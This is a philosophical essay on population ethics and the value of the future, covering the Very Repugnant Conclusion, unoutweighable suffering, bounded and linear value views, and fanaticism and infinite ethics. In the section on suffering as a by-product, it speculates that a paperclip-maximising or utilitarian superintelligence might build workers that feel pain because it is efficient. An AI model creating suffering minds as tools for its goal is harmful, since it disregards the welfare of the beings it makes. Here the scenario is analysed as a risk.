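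### The Very Repugnant Conclusion

The total view has the opposite problem, because it lets enough happiness make up for any amount of suffering. It implies the *Very Repugnant Conclusion*, which Arrhenius used in one of the impossibility theorems. On this conclusion, for any population of excellent lives and any number of terrible lives, a population of those terrible lives plus enough lives barely worth living would be better than the excellent one.

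Suppose the excellent population has N lives with welfare Q. The other has *n* lives at −*s* and *m* lives at a barely positive level ε. On the total view, the second population is better when *m*ε − *ns* is greater than NQ, which means

*m* > (NQ + *ns*)/ε

However large the right-hand side is, some *m* exceeds it, so the conclusion follows.

The example futures are already large enough to produce the Very Repugnant Conclusion. Adding 10^39 lives of unbroken agony to the barely-good future lowers its total from 10^42 to 9 × 10^41, which is still nine times the total for uniform bliss. According to *Critique of MacAskill's "Is It Good to Make Happy People?"*, MacAskill considers this conclusion the strongest objection to the view he favours. Knutsson complains that introductions to the subject usually focus on the ordinary Repugnant Conclusion, which is easier to accept.

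Giving suffering more weight doesn't avoid the problem. It replaces *ns* with *wns*, so the second population just needs more barely good lives. A critical level of 5 avoids it for lives with welfare below 5. However, Knutsson mentions a related objection, *Creating Hell to Please the Blissful*, which doesn't involve barely good lives. Raising the welfare of 10^39 people from 99 to 100 adds 10^39 units. On the total view, this would justify creating almost 10^37 lives of unbroken agony, and the critical-level view allows nearly as many.

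Mark Budolfson and Dean Spears argue that every plausible theory implies either the Very Repugnant Conclusion or something very similar. The Center for Reducing Suffering replies that this isn't true of theories on which nothing can offset suffering. It adds that the worst implications of those theories are less repugnant than those of rival theories.

### Mogensen's argument that some suffering can't be outweighed

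An intermediate view is that happiness can make up for ordinary suffering but not for the worst kind. Mogensen (2022) derives this view from five premises in *The weight of suffering* but does not endorse it.

1. Completeness: every pair of populations can be ranked.
2. Transitivity: these rankings fit together into a single order.
3. Separability: people who exist either way don't affect which population is better.
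4. Some number of tortured lives is worse than any number of lousy lives.
5. However many happy lives we add to a world, adding enough lives that aren't worth living alongside them makes the world worse than adding nobody. This holds even if the bad lives are only lousy.

Suppose one tortured life were no worse than some number *k* of lousy ones. By separability and transitivity, two tortured lives would be no worse than 2*k* lousy ones, three no worse than 3*k*, and so on. This would eventually contradict premise 4. Given completeness, one tortured life must therefore be worse than any number of lousy lives.

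However many blissful lives we add to a world, by premise 5 some number of lousy lives would make the whole addition bad. One tortured life is worse than all those lousy lives together, so by separability, replacing them with it would make the addition even worse. No amount of bliss can therefore make up for one tortured life, and the varied future would be worse than the empty one if a single person in it were tortured badly enough.

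Each premise has opponents:

| Who rejects it | Premise | What they have to accept |
|---|---|---|
| Chang, Parfit | Completeness | Some populations can't be ranked by the usual relations |
| Rachels, Temkin | Transitivity | "Better than" may not give a single ranking |
| Average and variable-value views | Separability | Unaffected lives, such as those of ancient Egyptians, can change the ranking |
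| Total and critical-level views | 4 | Enough lousy lives are worse than any number of tortured ones |
| Lexical total view | 5 | Some lives are good enough to justify any number of lousy ones |

Giving up completeness achieves little, because the other premises still imply that there is some number of tortured lives that no amount of happiness can outweigh. Ten billion would be a natural choice for that number, since the usual statement of the problem uses it. Mogensen cites an estimate that we should expect about 10^28 future people, so one tortured life in every billion billion would be enough to reach ten billion.

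Rejecting premise 4 is less implausible than it sounds. On the total view, ten billion lives at −100 are as bad as a trillion lives at −1, a ratio of only a hundred lousy lives to each tortured one. Some theorists say they don't find this repugnant.

The *lexical total view* rejects premise 5 by giving each life two scores, one for deep goods such as autonomy and meaning and one for trivial pleasures and pains. It adds up each score separately and uses the second total only to break ties in the first. Lousy lives are bad only on the second score, so no number of them can outweigh a life that is good on the first. Rejecting premise 5 could matter a great deal today. There are perhaps 10,000 trillion ants, and a trout may produce 20,000 young, nearly all of which soon die. If such lives are slightly worse than nothing, premise 5 implies that enough of them outweigh all human happiness.

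Some people accept the conclusion because of Ursula Le Guin's story about Omelas, a joyful city whose happiness depends on the misery of one child. A few citizens walk away when they learn this. Leaving doesn't help the child, so Mogensen suspects that readers sympathise with those who leave because the city wrongs the child, not because the child's suffering outweighs everyone's happiness. Mogensen doesn't have the same reaction if the child lives in a distant country and the city's happiness doesn't depend on the suffering, even if rescuing the child would destroy the city.

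The main problem with the conclusion is that it seems to make extinction desirable, since somebody will almost certainly have a terrible life. Supporters could set the threshold at suffering so severe that it may never occur. They could also say that we have reasons to preserve humanity that don't depend on which outcome is better.

### Suffering as a by-product

The mindless paperclip future contains no suffering, so someone who cares only about suffering ranks it equal to the empty future. But a paperclip maker might use conscious minds as tools, and those minds could suffer. In the conscious paperclip future, the workers' contentment scores only 10. With equal weights, that future would become worse than the empty one if about one worker in eleven were instead in agony at −100. If suffering had a weight of 100, about one in a thousand would be enough.

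By-products can be small, as argued earlier, and still make a future worse than an empty one. They are negligible beside the best possible future, but an empty future has a value of zero, so any net negative value is worse. Suppose a paperclip maker used only a millionth of its resources on conscious workers, whose average welfare was −10. There would be 10^33 lives with a total welfare of −10^34, which is more than 10^14 times as bad as common-sense utopia is good. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* calls this kind of risk "incidental", because the suffering is a side effect of pursuing another large-scale goal.

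Sotala and Gloor give reasons to take the risk seriously. Pain evolved because it guides behaviour, and it may be the simplest way to do so. A superintelligence might therefore give its worker robots or software agents something like pain if that made them work better. Humans evolved empathy partly because they had to cooperate, but a superintelligence with no rivals would have no such reason to care how its workers felt.

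A central planner's workers might also have more use for pain than for pleasure. The psychologist Barbara Fredrickson has proposed that negative emotions trigger specific responses, such as fleeing from danger, while joy encourages play, which builds skills and friendships. A planner that supplied everything its workers needed might want the quick responses but have little use for the play.

Even an AI with a nontrivial goal could create a future worse than an empty one. Bostrom estimated that we lose 10^14 potential lives for each second we delay settling space. A utilitarian superintelligence that took this figure literally might use suffering robots because designing painless ones would take too long.

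There are also good reasons for doubt. Suffering may require something specific that most tools would lack, such as a particular kind of self-model. A superintelligence could also design its workers from scratch, and might find better ways to guide them than pain. Sotala and Gloor cite an argument that people who cause suffering are mostly "not evil, just lazy", so cheaper technology, such as meat grown from cells, could end factory farming. This argument is encouraging only where the painless method is also cheaper.

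Carl Shulman offers a different reason for optimism. If some civilisations deliberately create as much pleasure as they can, that pleasure could exceed all the accidental suffering. Even a slight preference for creating pleasure over pain might then make the total positive. But this assumes that pleasure can create at least as much value per unit of resources as suffering can destroy. It also assumes that somebody is free to create the pleasure, which would not be the case if a single paperclip maker controlled the universe.

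### Does suffering add up without limit?

On the Saturation View, happiness of any one kind can add only a limited amount of value. In Forethought's draft, MacAskill considers three ways to treat suffering.

The first option is to limit how much value happiness can add, but not how much suffering can subtract. Every victim then counts equally, but a tiny chance of enough suffering can outweigh near-certain bliss. If the best possible future has value B, a one-in-a-trillion risk of suffering more than a trillion times as bad as B is good makes an otherwise perfect prospect worse than an empty future. The suffering needn't be severe, because enough lousy lives would add up to the same amount. MacAskill points out that a billion galaxies of certain suffering could then be better than a billion billion galaxies of bliss with a minuscule chance of a vast number of lousy lives. He thinks accepting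 this would undermine much of the reason for adopting the Saturation View.

The second option is to give suffering a floor as far below zero as the ceiling is above it. This leads to what MacAskill calls the "cheap suffering" problem. Suppose the nine-cell model starts with 40,000 lives of agony at −100, all of the same corner type. Adding another 40,000 people who suffer just as much lowers the score by only about 0.000002. Adding one barely pleasant experience with welfare 0.001 raises it by about 0.001, so the world counts as better with both additions.

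The third option is to set the floor further from zero than the ceiling. This fits the common belief that the worst futures are worse than the best ones are good. It also implies that some large and varied population of suffering lives is so bad that no happy population could make up for it. Near the floor, additional suffering still lowers a future's value very little.

In a later post on a personal blog, MacAskill suggests that all suffering could count as a single type. A hell with varied torments would then be no worse than a uniform one with the same total suffering. But if that single type can saturate, a new kind of torture would barely worsen a world that already had enough of the others.

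MacAskill replies that giving too little weight to added suffering is a problem for any theory that limits how bad things can get and ranks gambles by their expected value. Suppose a universe is equally likely to be empty or to already contain an enormous amount of suffering. An action would add one barely good life if the universe is empty and a trillion suffering lives if it isn't. If there is already so much suffering that the trillion extra lives make almost no difference by the theory's count, the theory recommends the action. The Saturation View is therefore not uniquely bad in this respect, but its recommendation is no easier to accept.

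MacAskill would also reduce the problem by having suffering saturate only at astronomical numbers, but whole futures can contain such numbers. In the simplified version of the theory, where K is 10^38, suppose every worker in the conscious paperclip future had welfare −10 instead of 10. Doubling the number of workers would add 10^39 miserable lives but make that future only about 5% worse. A much deeper floor would count those lives almost in full, but it would also let small risks dominate. If the worst future were ten million times as bad as the best one is good, a chance of just over one in ten million of the worst would outweigh an otherwise certain prospect of the best.

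## How close do ordinary good futures come to the best one?

A future can be almost free of suffering and still fall far short of the best one. Common-sense utopia, for example, has most of the uniform bliss future's value on the average view but almost none of it on the total view. People who agree that it would be a wonderful place to live can therefore disagree about whether it is mostly-great, meaning it has more than half the value of a best feasible future.

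In *No Easy Eutopia*, Forethought calls a moral view *easygoing* if a wide range of futures come close to the best on that view, and *fussy* if few do. A view counts as fussy if a future that is mostly great by its standards has less than about a 1% chance of happening, assuming that humanity survives and that people try no harder than they do today to bring about whatever is best. Forethought concludes that most plausible views are fussy.

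### How much damage one flaw can do

Most moral views imply that the present world has a disastrous flaw, though they disagree about what it is. Tens of billions of animals live in misery on factory farms each year, and their suffering may outweigh most or all of the gains in human welfare. Opponents of abortion point to more than 70 million abortions a year, over a hundred times the number of homicides. Many people don't think of either as a catastrophe. Forethought argues that people in common-sense utopia could be just as unaware of a serious flaw in their own world.

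People might ban the most valuable experiences as unnatural, much as most countries now ban recreational drugs. They might own digital minds that enjoy their work but could have had far better lives. Giving those minds full voting rights could also be a mistake, because the minds would soon outnumber humans, and someone who thinks human values are especially important might then expect almost everything worthwhile to be lost. People might also care too little about later years. If all years were otherwise equally good and people discounted each one by 2% relative to the year before, they would give up everything more than 200 years away to double the value of the present year.

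To show how such mistakes could combine, Forethought uses a simple model in which the value of a future is the product of N factors:

V = X₁ × X₂ × … × X_N

In this model, a future's value V is the product of N independent factors, each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The average factor is 0.5, so the average V is 2^−N, or about 0.03 with five factors. With those five factors, a future at the 75th percentile scores only 0.034, and one at the 99.9th percentile scores 0.48. A single low factor is enough to make V small. In one example from Forethought, the factors are 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87. Their average is 0.78, but their product is 0.021.

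The reasons for multiplying are mostly analogies. Wealth roughly follows the pattern we would expect if many factors multiplied together. A life that is going well in every way except for severe depression may be closer to the median life than to the best. This example shows that one problem can do a lot of damage, but few people would say that depression makes an otherwise fortunate life almost worthless.

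The model lets any factor fall to zero, so it assumes that a single flaw can eliminate all of a future's value. If each of the five factors ranged from 0.8 to 1 instead, the average future would score 0.59 and the worst possible one 0.33. The model also leaves out futures worse than extinction, because its factors are never negative.

The table shows what happens to five factors if we drop independence or take their average instead of their product.

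| How the factors combine | Average value | 99.99th percentile | Share of futures that are mostly-great |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplied, independent | 0.03 | 0.64 | 0.6% |
| Multiplied, perfectly correlated | 0.17 | 1.00 | 13% |
| Averaged, independent | 0.50 | 0.92 | 62% |

So the same five factors can make mostly-great futures either very rare or more likely than not. In the second row, a future that does well on one factor does equally well on all of them. MacAskill notes in *How to make the future better* that this raises the average from 1/32 to 1/6 without improving any single factor on average. Real factors are probably correlated to some extent, because a wise and well-informed society would be more likely to get each of them right. MacAskill also argues that one decision-maker who settled every question might produce more expected value than many who settled one each, even if the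 single decision-maker did somewhat worse on each. He finds this intriguing but warns that centralised power has a terrible record.

*How hard to achieve is eutopia?* (MacAskill and finm, 2025), a forum post by MacAskill and Moorhouse, summarises the argument. In a comment there, Carl Shulman objects that if a future's value is the product of many factors, fixing one still leaves the future close to worthless. Raising its value from 10^−10 to 10^−9 of the best is a tenfold improvement, but it gains almost nothing compared with protecting a future in which people were going to get everything right. MacAskill replies that this is true with a hundred factors but perhaps not with five, and that people could improve several factors at once.

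### Why linear views are fussy

On a linear view, the most value that anyone can achieve grows in proportion to the resources used. A future's share of the best possible value is then

(share of resources used) × (value per unit of resources, relative to the best use)

A mostly-great future needs both of these to be above half, and even 70% of each falls just short, because multiplying them gives 49%. An ideal society that filled the Milky Way and went no further would achieve about one part in 20 billion of the best future's value.

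In the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse warns that a future worth a tiny fraction of the best one may sound barren, but even our own world with all its harm and pain removed might be worth no more than that.

A linear view also requires almost the best use of resources, though the reason is less obvious. On such a view, each region contributes value independently of the others at large scales, so the best future repeats the most efficient use of a given amount of resources everywhere. Forethought suggests that this use could be a whole planet with a long history, or a brief experience of bliss on a computer the size of a sugar cube. Perhaps very few other uses come close. On the total view, for example, the barely-good future produces ten times as much welfare per star as the uniform bliss future. If the barely-good future is feasible and sets the benchmark,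 neither uniform bliss nor the varied future is mostly-great.

The argument depends on value per unit of resources having a *fat tail*, meaning that extreme values are much more common than on a bell curve. Wealth, city sizes and scientific citations all follow this pattern, and experiences may too. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love. Fyodor Dostoevsky wrote that a few seconds of the bliss he felt during his epilepsy could be worth ten years of life, though Forethought suspects both men of exaggerating.

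Gómez-Emilsson and Percy (2023), in *The heavy-tailed valence hypothesis*, looked for evidence that people's most intense pleasures and pains are at least a hundred times as intense as their mildest. In 2019 they asked people on Mechanical Turk, a website that pays for small tasks, how many times as intense their most pleasurable experience was as their second most pleasurable, and asked the same about pain. After they removed likely bots, 97 people remained, and the median answer was 2 for both pleasure and pain. Doubling the intensity of a mild experience six or seven times would make it about a hundred times as intense. In simulations, the answers for pleasure also fitted a fat-tailed distribution of experiences better than a bell curve.

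It is hard to know how literally to take these answers. About one in six people who gave usable ratios scored their second most intense experience above their most intense one on a 0 to 10 scale, which suggests that some struggled with the numbers. Over 85% gave a larger ratio than their scores implied. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy think this happens because the scale squeezes extreme experiences together at the top, but it would also happen if people used "twice as intense" as a figure of speech. They call the survey a pilot and recommend a larger one.

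Even a perfect survey of this kind wouldn't settle the question, because it measures how much experiences vary but not how many resources it takes to produce them. If a pleasure a hundred times as intense as another needed a hundred times as much energy, both would yield the same value per unit of energy.

Forethought adds that if we are unsure whether the tail is fat, our overall expectations should still have a fat tail, because the fat-tailed possibility accounts for the extremes. But someone could accept this and still be 90% sure that most sensible uses of resources are nearly as good as the best, in which case they should also think that a good enough use is probably easy to find.

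### The case for an easygoing view

If common-sense utopia isn't mostly-great, we should be willing to give it up for a 60% chance of a best feasible future and a 40% chance of extinction. To many people this seems plainly wrong. MacAskill and finm report that their own intuitions strongly favour common-sense utopia over a 10% chance of the best future, even if extinction would be a few hundred years away and so wouldn't threaten anyone alive today. But that intuition implies only that common-sense utopia is worth more than 0.1. To show that it is mostly-great, we need to reject the 60% gamble as well.

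There is also an argument for the intuition that common-sense utopia is nearly as good as the best future. Most of what people want for themselves and their families, such as health, freedom, love and interesting things to do, takes few resources, and common-sense utopia provides all of it. If satisfying these wants is most of what matters, billions of extra galaxies can improve the future only a little. A supporter of the total view will reply that this leaves out the people who could live in those galaxies.

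Forethought offers a psychological explanation for the intuition: people may overrate common-sense utopia because it seems just within reach. Similarly, people often think that life would be nearly perfect if they had some particular thing, and then they get it and want more. But rising expectations don't show that the higher standard is the right one. Forethought also acknowledges that the comparison could mislead, since people could be perfectly content while wasting most of the future's potential.

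### What the limit applies to

The simplest way to conclude that common-sense utopia is nearly as good as the best future is to adopt a bounded view, where value levels off as resources grow. Whether such a view is easygoing depends on what the limit applies to.

Suppose the limit applies to the whole universe, whose value is *x*/(*x* + 1,000), where *x* is the total amount of good in it. Other civilisations have produced 1,000 units, and humanity can add at most 1. If we add half a unit, we achieve 50.01% of the value we could have added. The curve is almost straight over such a small range, so the view is linear in practice and therefore fussy. Tarsney and Thomas's theorem shows that large background populations have a similar effect on variable-value views. This argument only works if there is a great deal of value outside our control, such as that produced by other civilisations. If humanity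 is alone, a limit on the value of the universe could make a real difference.

The limit could instead apply only to the value humanity adds, regardless of what exists elsewhere. Such *difference-making* views can favour plans that give the universe worse prospects. Suppose aliens have produced either 0 or 10 units of good, with equal probability, and we value our own contribution *y* at *y*/(*y* + 5).

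- Plan A adds 10 units either way, so the universe ends up with 10 or 20.
- Plan B adds 21 units if the aliens produced nothing and 1 unit if they produced 10, so the universe ends up with 21 or 11.

Plan B is at least as likely as plan A to reach any given total, and more likely to reach some totals. But this view ranks plan A higher, because plan A scores 0.67 on average and plan B only 0.49. The view therefore violates stochastic dominance, which Forethought considers a major problem for such views.

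### Counting good and bad things

A limit on humanity's contribution also has to cover futures that contain both good and bad things. Let *g* be the amount of good in a future and *b* the amount of bad, measured so that each star system can contain 1 unit of either. Suppose common-sense utopia contains 1 unit of good, and let *f*(*x*) = *x*/(*x* + 1). Common-sense utopia then scores 0.5, on the border of being mostly-great. We can combine good and bad in two ways:

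- Separately: V = *f*(*g*) − *f*(*b*)
- Jointly: V = *f*(*g* − *b*), provided *g* is at least as large as *b*

| Future | *g* | *b* | Separately | Jointly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly good, some bad | 10 | 1 | 0.41 | 0.90 |
| Half as much good, nothing bad | 5 | 0 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Every star in use, one system bad | 10^22 | 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| A million good galaxies, a million bad ones | 5 × 10^17 | 5 × 10^17 | 0 | 0 |
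| The same, plus one common-sense utopia | 5 × 10^17 + 1 | 5 × 10^17 | 0.00 | 0.50 |

If we count good and bad things separately, one bad star system in 10^22 is enough to keep an otherwise excellent civilisation from being mostly-great. The same fraction of the world's present wealth, which Forethought puts at $400 trillion, is about four millionths of a cent. Producing enough good is easy on this view, but a large civilisation would have to eliminate bad things almost completely.

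We could soften this result by subtracting *b*/(*b* + 1,000) instead, so that one bad system lowers the score by only 0.001. But a future with one star system of bliss and one of agony would then score 0.499, almost as much as a future with only the bliss, which is hard to accept. If the worst futures are instead much worse than the best ones are good, an even smaller amount of bad would spoil a future.

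In a reply to MacAskill and finm, the commenter OscarD doubts that it makes sense to count good and bad separately, because it is unclear whether to sort moments, lives or galaxies. The choice could completely change the result. If we sort moments, every headache in an excellent life adds to the bad total, whereas if we sort galaxies, a bad star system in a good galaxy makes almost no difference.

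Counting jointly avoids this problem, since a future with a substantial share of bad things can still be close to the best. This is the only kind of view that Forethought thinks is probably easygoing. However, it has a "scale-tipping" problem. In the last two rows of the table, adding one happy solar system to two million galaxies turns a future no better than extinction into one that is almost mostly-great.

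OscarD suggests using a kind of variable-value view to avoid scale-tipping. One more happy solar system would barely change the average across two million galaxies, so the score would stay close to zero. Such a view can also place common-sense utopia close to uniform bliss, as the earlier scores showed.

MacAskill agrees that this solves the scale-tipping problem. But he objects that the limit would still have to apply only to humanity's contribution, that the view would violate separability, and that it would probably favour extinction. The last problem presumably arises because OscarD sets no limit on how bad a future can be. OscarD accepts that these are serious weaknesses but still thinks an unbounded linear view is the most likely to be right.

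### Averaging over moral views

People who aren't sure which view is right might try to average them. Forethought imagines someone who gives three views equal credence. The figures in the table are illustrative.

| Future | Unbounded | Bounded above and below | Bounded above only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best feasible | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Common-sense utopia | 0.0001 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
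| Worst feasible | −1 | −1 | −10,000 |

Averaging across the second row gives common-sense utopia a value of 0.53, just enough to count as mostly-great. But this assumes that the difference between extinction and the best future is equally important on all three views. That assumption is arbitrary, and other ways of putting the views on a common scale can reverse a decision.

Suppose we must choose between two options. The safety-focused option has a 5% chance of the best future, a 90% chance of common-sense utopia and a 5% chance of extinction. The upside-focused option has a 70% chance of the best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of the worst future. The scores below are calculated from the figures above and are comparable only within a row.

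| What we assume the views agree on | Safety-focused | Upside-focused |
|---|---|---|
| The gap between extinction and the best future | 0.53 | −333 |
| The gap between the worst future and the best | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Different gaps for different pairs of views | 167 | 1,667 |

In the first row, the upside-focused option does terribly because a 10% chance of the worst future subtracts 1,000 from its score on the third view. In the second row, we shrink that view's scale until its range is no larger than the others', and the upside-focused option comes out slightly ahead.

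The third row compares the views in pairs. Bad things add up without limit on both the unbounded view and the view with only an upper limit, so we can suppose that the worst future is equally bad on both. We can also suppose that the best future is equally good on the two bounded views. The best future is then worth 10,000 times as much on the unbounded view as on either bounded view, so the upside-focused option wins easily. It would still win if someone had only 9% credence in the unbounded view and split the rest equally between the other two.

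A fourth method rescales each view's values so that the value of the future varies by the same amount on every view, given some estimate of how likely each future is. Forethought calculates that the two options are almost equally good under this method, with the safety-focused one slightly ahead.

Forethought objects to the first two methods because they make a view's influence depend on the size of the universe. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the part of the universe we can affect is more than a billion times larger than they had thought. If the value of the best future is fixed at 1, anyone who learned this should have given the unbounded view less than a billionth of its previous weight in choices with effects of a known size, which seems absurd. Forethought tentatively concludes that unbounded views should have more influence than bounded ones when all the options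 are better than extinction, so an average of the views would be fussy.

A footnote to the same essay gives a possible reply. If we didn't yet know what our universe was like, someone with an unbounded view would mostly want influence in universes where far more value is possible than in ours, perhaps an infinite amount. On that approach, we should give unbounded views very little weight when deciding what to do here.

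### Could people still reach a narrow target?

Mostly-great futures could be rare among possible futures and still be likely if people aim for them, just as engineers build aeroplanes even though very few ways of shaping metal produce something that flies. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) considers two ways people might successfully aim for a mostly-great future.

The first is that nearly everyone comes to understand what is good and wants to bring it about. People already agree that health, wealth and freedom are valuable. Like the agreement between theories of welfare, this agreement may not last once everyone has plenty of all three. Forethought compares moral reflection to walking. People who set off from the same spot in slightly different directions are still close together after 10 metres, but not after 100 miles.

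Past moral progress is only weak evidence that people will converge. Many victims of slavery and discrimination could protest and organise, but chickens can't, nor can people who will exist only if somebody creates them. Advanced AI could help by correcting factual mistakes and bad reasoning, but people might choose AI advisers that share their assumptions, as politicians now do with human advisers.

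The argument also applies whether or not there are objective moral truths. If there are, they may be so strange that people would avoid learning them, or wouldn't want to act on them after learning them. If there aren't, there is little reason to expect people with different starting points to end up with the same values.

Great wealth might make people more altruistic, because most people want only so much for themselves, but billionaires' giving so far offers little support for this. Forethought estimates that the world's billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return. They give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that income. Selfish desires can also keep growing. For example, someone might want to own galaxies as collector's items.

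The second possibility is that only some people aim at what is best, but they trade with everyone else. Suppose most people want common-sense utopia and a minority are total utilitarians. The majority could take the Milky Way and leave the minority every other galaxy, and both groups would get nearly everything they wanted. Groups could also share resources by creating beings with enough bliss to satisfy hedonists and enough wisdom to satisfy people who value wisdom.

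Trade is much less useful between people with different linear views, because each group wants all the resources for its own purpose. As a rough guess, Forethought suggests that people with linear preferences of any kind might outnumber altruists by ten to one. If so, and if wealth were equal, altruists would control only about a tenth of the resources that these people compete for. Even if all the altruists agreed on the correct linear view, they would have far less than the half that a mostly-great future requires.

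Bargaining also creates opportunities for threats. Somebody who doesn't care about animals could threaten to mistreat vast numbers of them unless people who do care hand over resources. If people carry out such threats on even a small scale, a mostly-great future becomes unlikely on any view that gives bad things much more weight than good ones or counts the two separately. Forethought argues that if people can prevent threats, trade could lead to a mostly-great future on every view except the linear ones. This seems too optimistic for views that count good and bad separately. On those views, one bad star system in 10^22 is enough to keep a future from being mostly great, and neglect or accident could easily cause that much suffering without threats.

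Trade may also fail if a majority bans things that only a minority values, or if only a few people hold power, since the correct view might have no supporters among them. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, a review of the series that includes both essays, calls the main argument "surprisingly robust" but says that much of the speculation about how the future will go is excessive.

In an earlier book, MacAskill wrote that the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, was less than 1% of what it might be. According to Forethought, he raised this to nearly 10% after hearing some of these arguments, then lowered it to between 5% and 10%. We can't infer the value of a typical future from this average. It could mean that there is up to a 10% chance of an almost perfect future and little value otherwise, or that people with the right values will almost certainly control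 5% to 10% of the resources.

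## Can futures be ranked when the stakes are infinite or the odds tiny?

An estimate of the future's expected value, such as MacAskill's 5% to 10%, depends on how good each possible future is and how likely it is. If value has no upper limit, one very unlikely future can account for most of the expected value. On the total view, common-sense utopia is worth 8 × 10^19 and uniform bliss is worth 10^41. A one in 10^21 chance of uniform bliss, with extinction otherwise, has an expected value of 10^20, so it ranks above a guaranteed common-sense utopia.

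*Fanaticism* is the general version of this claim. For any guaranteed good, however large, and any probability, however small, there is some greater good for which a chance that small is better than the guarantee. This follows from steps that each look reasonable, though many people find the conclusion absurd.

### The argument from small steps

In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) describe a dying person who has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years but works only 99.9% of the time. Each further swap again multiplies the years by ten and makes the ticket 0.1% less likely to work. The person keeps accepting because each swap adds so little risk for so much more life. After 50,000 swaps, the ticket is good for 10^50,000 years, but the chance that it works is below one in 10^21,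 and the person dies that night.

We can run the same argument on futures, starting from common-sense utopia and multiplying total welfare by ten with each swap. After 21 swaps, the prize contains as much welfare as the varied future, and the chance of getting it is still about 98%. The reachable stars couldn't support many more tenfold increases. But nobody can be certain that physics sets this limit, and a fanatic would care about even a tiny chance that it doesn't.

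Beckstead and Thomas prove that there are only three ways to respond:

- Accept that a negligible chance of a vast prize can be better than any sure thing. They call this recklessness, and it is essentially fanaticism.
- Refuse some swap in which the probability barely falls, however much larger the new prize is. They call this timidity.
- Deny transitivity, so that each ticket can be better than the one before without the last being better than the first.

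If timidity is false, a large enough increase in the prize can always make up for a slight fall in its probability. Repeating this trade enough times brings the probability as close to zero as we like. If "better than" is transitive, the final gamble is better than the original guarantee. Denying transitivity blocks this proof but, as with the Mere Addition Paradox, leaves no single ranking of futures.

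### The cost of refusing a swap

People who refuse a swap usually think that value levels off at some limit. This can make their ranking of plans depend strangely on distant places. Suppose a faraway galaxy that we can't affect contains *n* happy lives with probability *p* and is otherwise empty. Plan B creates *n* lives here with a tiny probability *q*, and only if that galaxy is empty. Plan C creates *N* lives here if and only if that galaxy contains *n* lives. If *N* is a trillion times *n*, and *p* is a trillion times *q*, plan C seems far better.

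Across the whole universe, however, plan B gives a *p* + *q* chance of *n* lives, while plan C gives a *p* chance of *n* + *N* lives. Choosing plan C thus trades a slightly higher chance of some lives for a much larger total. A timid theory has to reject some trade of this kind.

Timidity can also require extreme caution. Suppose ten billion years of happy life is already very close to the limit. A coin toss that gives either ten billion happy years or an hour of misery could then be better than one that gives either 10^80 happy years or an hour and one second of misery.

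Even if value has an upper limit, a long shot can still be the better choice. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose historians believe that the past was wonderful but can't quite rule out a conspiracy to hide its horrors. If the past was wonderful, value is already near its limit, so a modest benefit to everyone alive adds almost nothing. A plan that would help only a few people, and would help them only if the conspiracy theory is true, could therefore be better.

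Someone could instead ignore extreme outcomes whose probability is below some very low threshold, except to break ties. But then creating 10^80 lives with a probability just under the threshold would be no better than creating one life with a probability just over it.

Forethought argues that the Saturation View gives a principled reason to stop trading safer futures for riskier ones with more welfare. Once a future contains nearly every kind of good experience in abundance, multiplying its welfare by ten would mostly add near-copies, which are worth too little to justify the risk. But that point may come very late. In the simplified version used to score the example futures, the varied future is 10^21 times as good as common-sense utopia, so any chance of it above one in 10^21 is still better than a guarantee of common-sense utopia. The view's ceiling on value prevents fanaticism in the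 strict sense, but it rules out gambles like this one only if the ceiling isn't far above common-sense utopia.

### The cost of accepting every swap

The St Petersburg gamble pays 2 units of value with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on. Every possible payout is finite, but each adds 1 to the expected value, so the expected value is infinite. Someone who maximised expected value would therefore give up any winnings to play again. That makes the gamble better than every one of its possible results, which seems incoherent.

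Beckstead and Thomas construct a similar gamble for any reckless theory. To escape it, a fanatic would have to deny that one gamble is at least as good as another if its result is at least as good whatever happens.

Fanatics also have reason to give up any finite amount of value for a chance of infinite value. If a tiny chance of some vast but finite good beats a sure thing, the same chance of an infinite good must beat it too. Beckstead and Thomas imagine that our descendants correctly become almost certain that infinite value is impossible. They can either build a utopia or research ways of achieving infinite value. If they were fanatics, they would probably put nearly all their resources into the research for as long as they had the slightest doubt that infinite value was impossible.

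Some philosophers think fanaticism is still the best option. Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* calls it "highly plausible" compared with the alternatives, partly because people who reject it must let rankings depend on remote events, including those in ancient Egypt. Russell's *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (2021) examines one of Wilkinson's arguments alongside Beckstead and Thomas's point about distant places. Wilkinson's *Egyptology and Fanaticism* defends the Egyptian argument against objections from Russell and others.

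People who only suspect that value is unlimited may also have to act like fanatics. Suppose they are 99% confident in a view that puts a limit on value and 1% confident in the total view, and they rank gambles by a weighted sum of the values the two views assign. That sum has no limit, so a large enough prize can outweigh any certain good, however unlikely the prize is. Beckstead and Thomas note that this could count against treating moral uncertainty like uncertainty about facts.

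### Why ordinary sums fail in an infinite universe

The universe may already contain infinite welfare. Ord (2025), in *Evaluating the Infinite*, notes that some mainstream cosmological theories suggest an infinite universe with infinitely many inhabited planets. If so, each example future would fill only a small part of a universe that contains infinite welfare whatever we do.

The total view stops working when the universe contains infinite value. Adding or subtracting a finite amount, even 10^41, leaves an infinite total unchanged, so on this view ending world hunger would be no better than causing a famine. If the universe contains both infinite happiness and infinite suffering, its total value is undefined. Suppose one future has an infinite population with welfare of +2 each and another infinite population at −1 each, while a second future has one at +1 and another at −2. The first future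 seems better, but the total view can't rank them.

Giving up on comparing infinite futures is hard to defend. In *On infinite ethics*, Carlsmith imagines being God and having to create either an infinite heaven or an infinite hell, a choice it would be absurd to make by tossing a coin.

Two tests show how much of the ranking each repair restores. In the local test, only our reachable region differs, and the rest of an infinite universe stays the same. In the global test, infinitely many regions like ours all contain the same example future. With ordinary sums, all seven futures tie in the local test if the total value in the rest of the universe is infinite, while in the global test the five futures with conscious beings tie, ahead of the other two.

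### Totals in expanding regions

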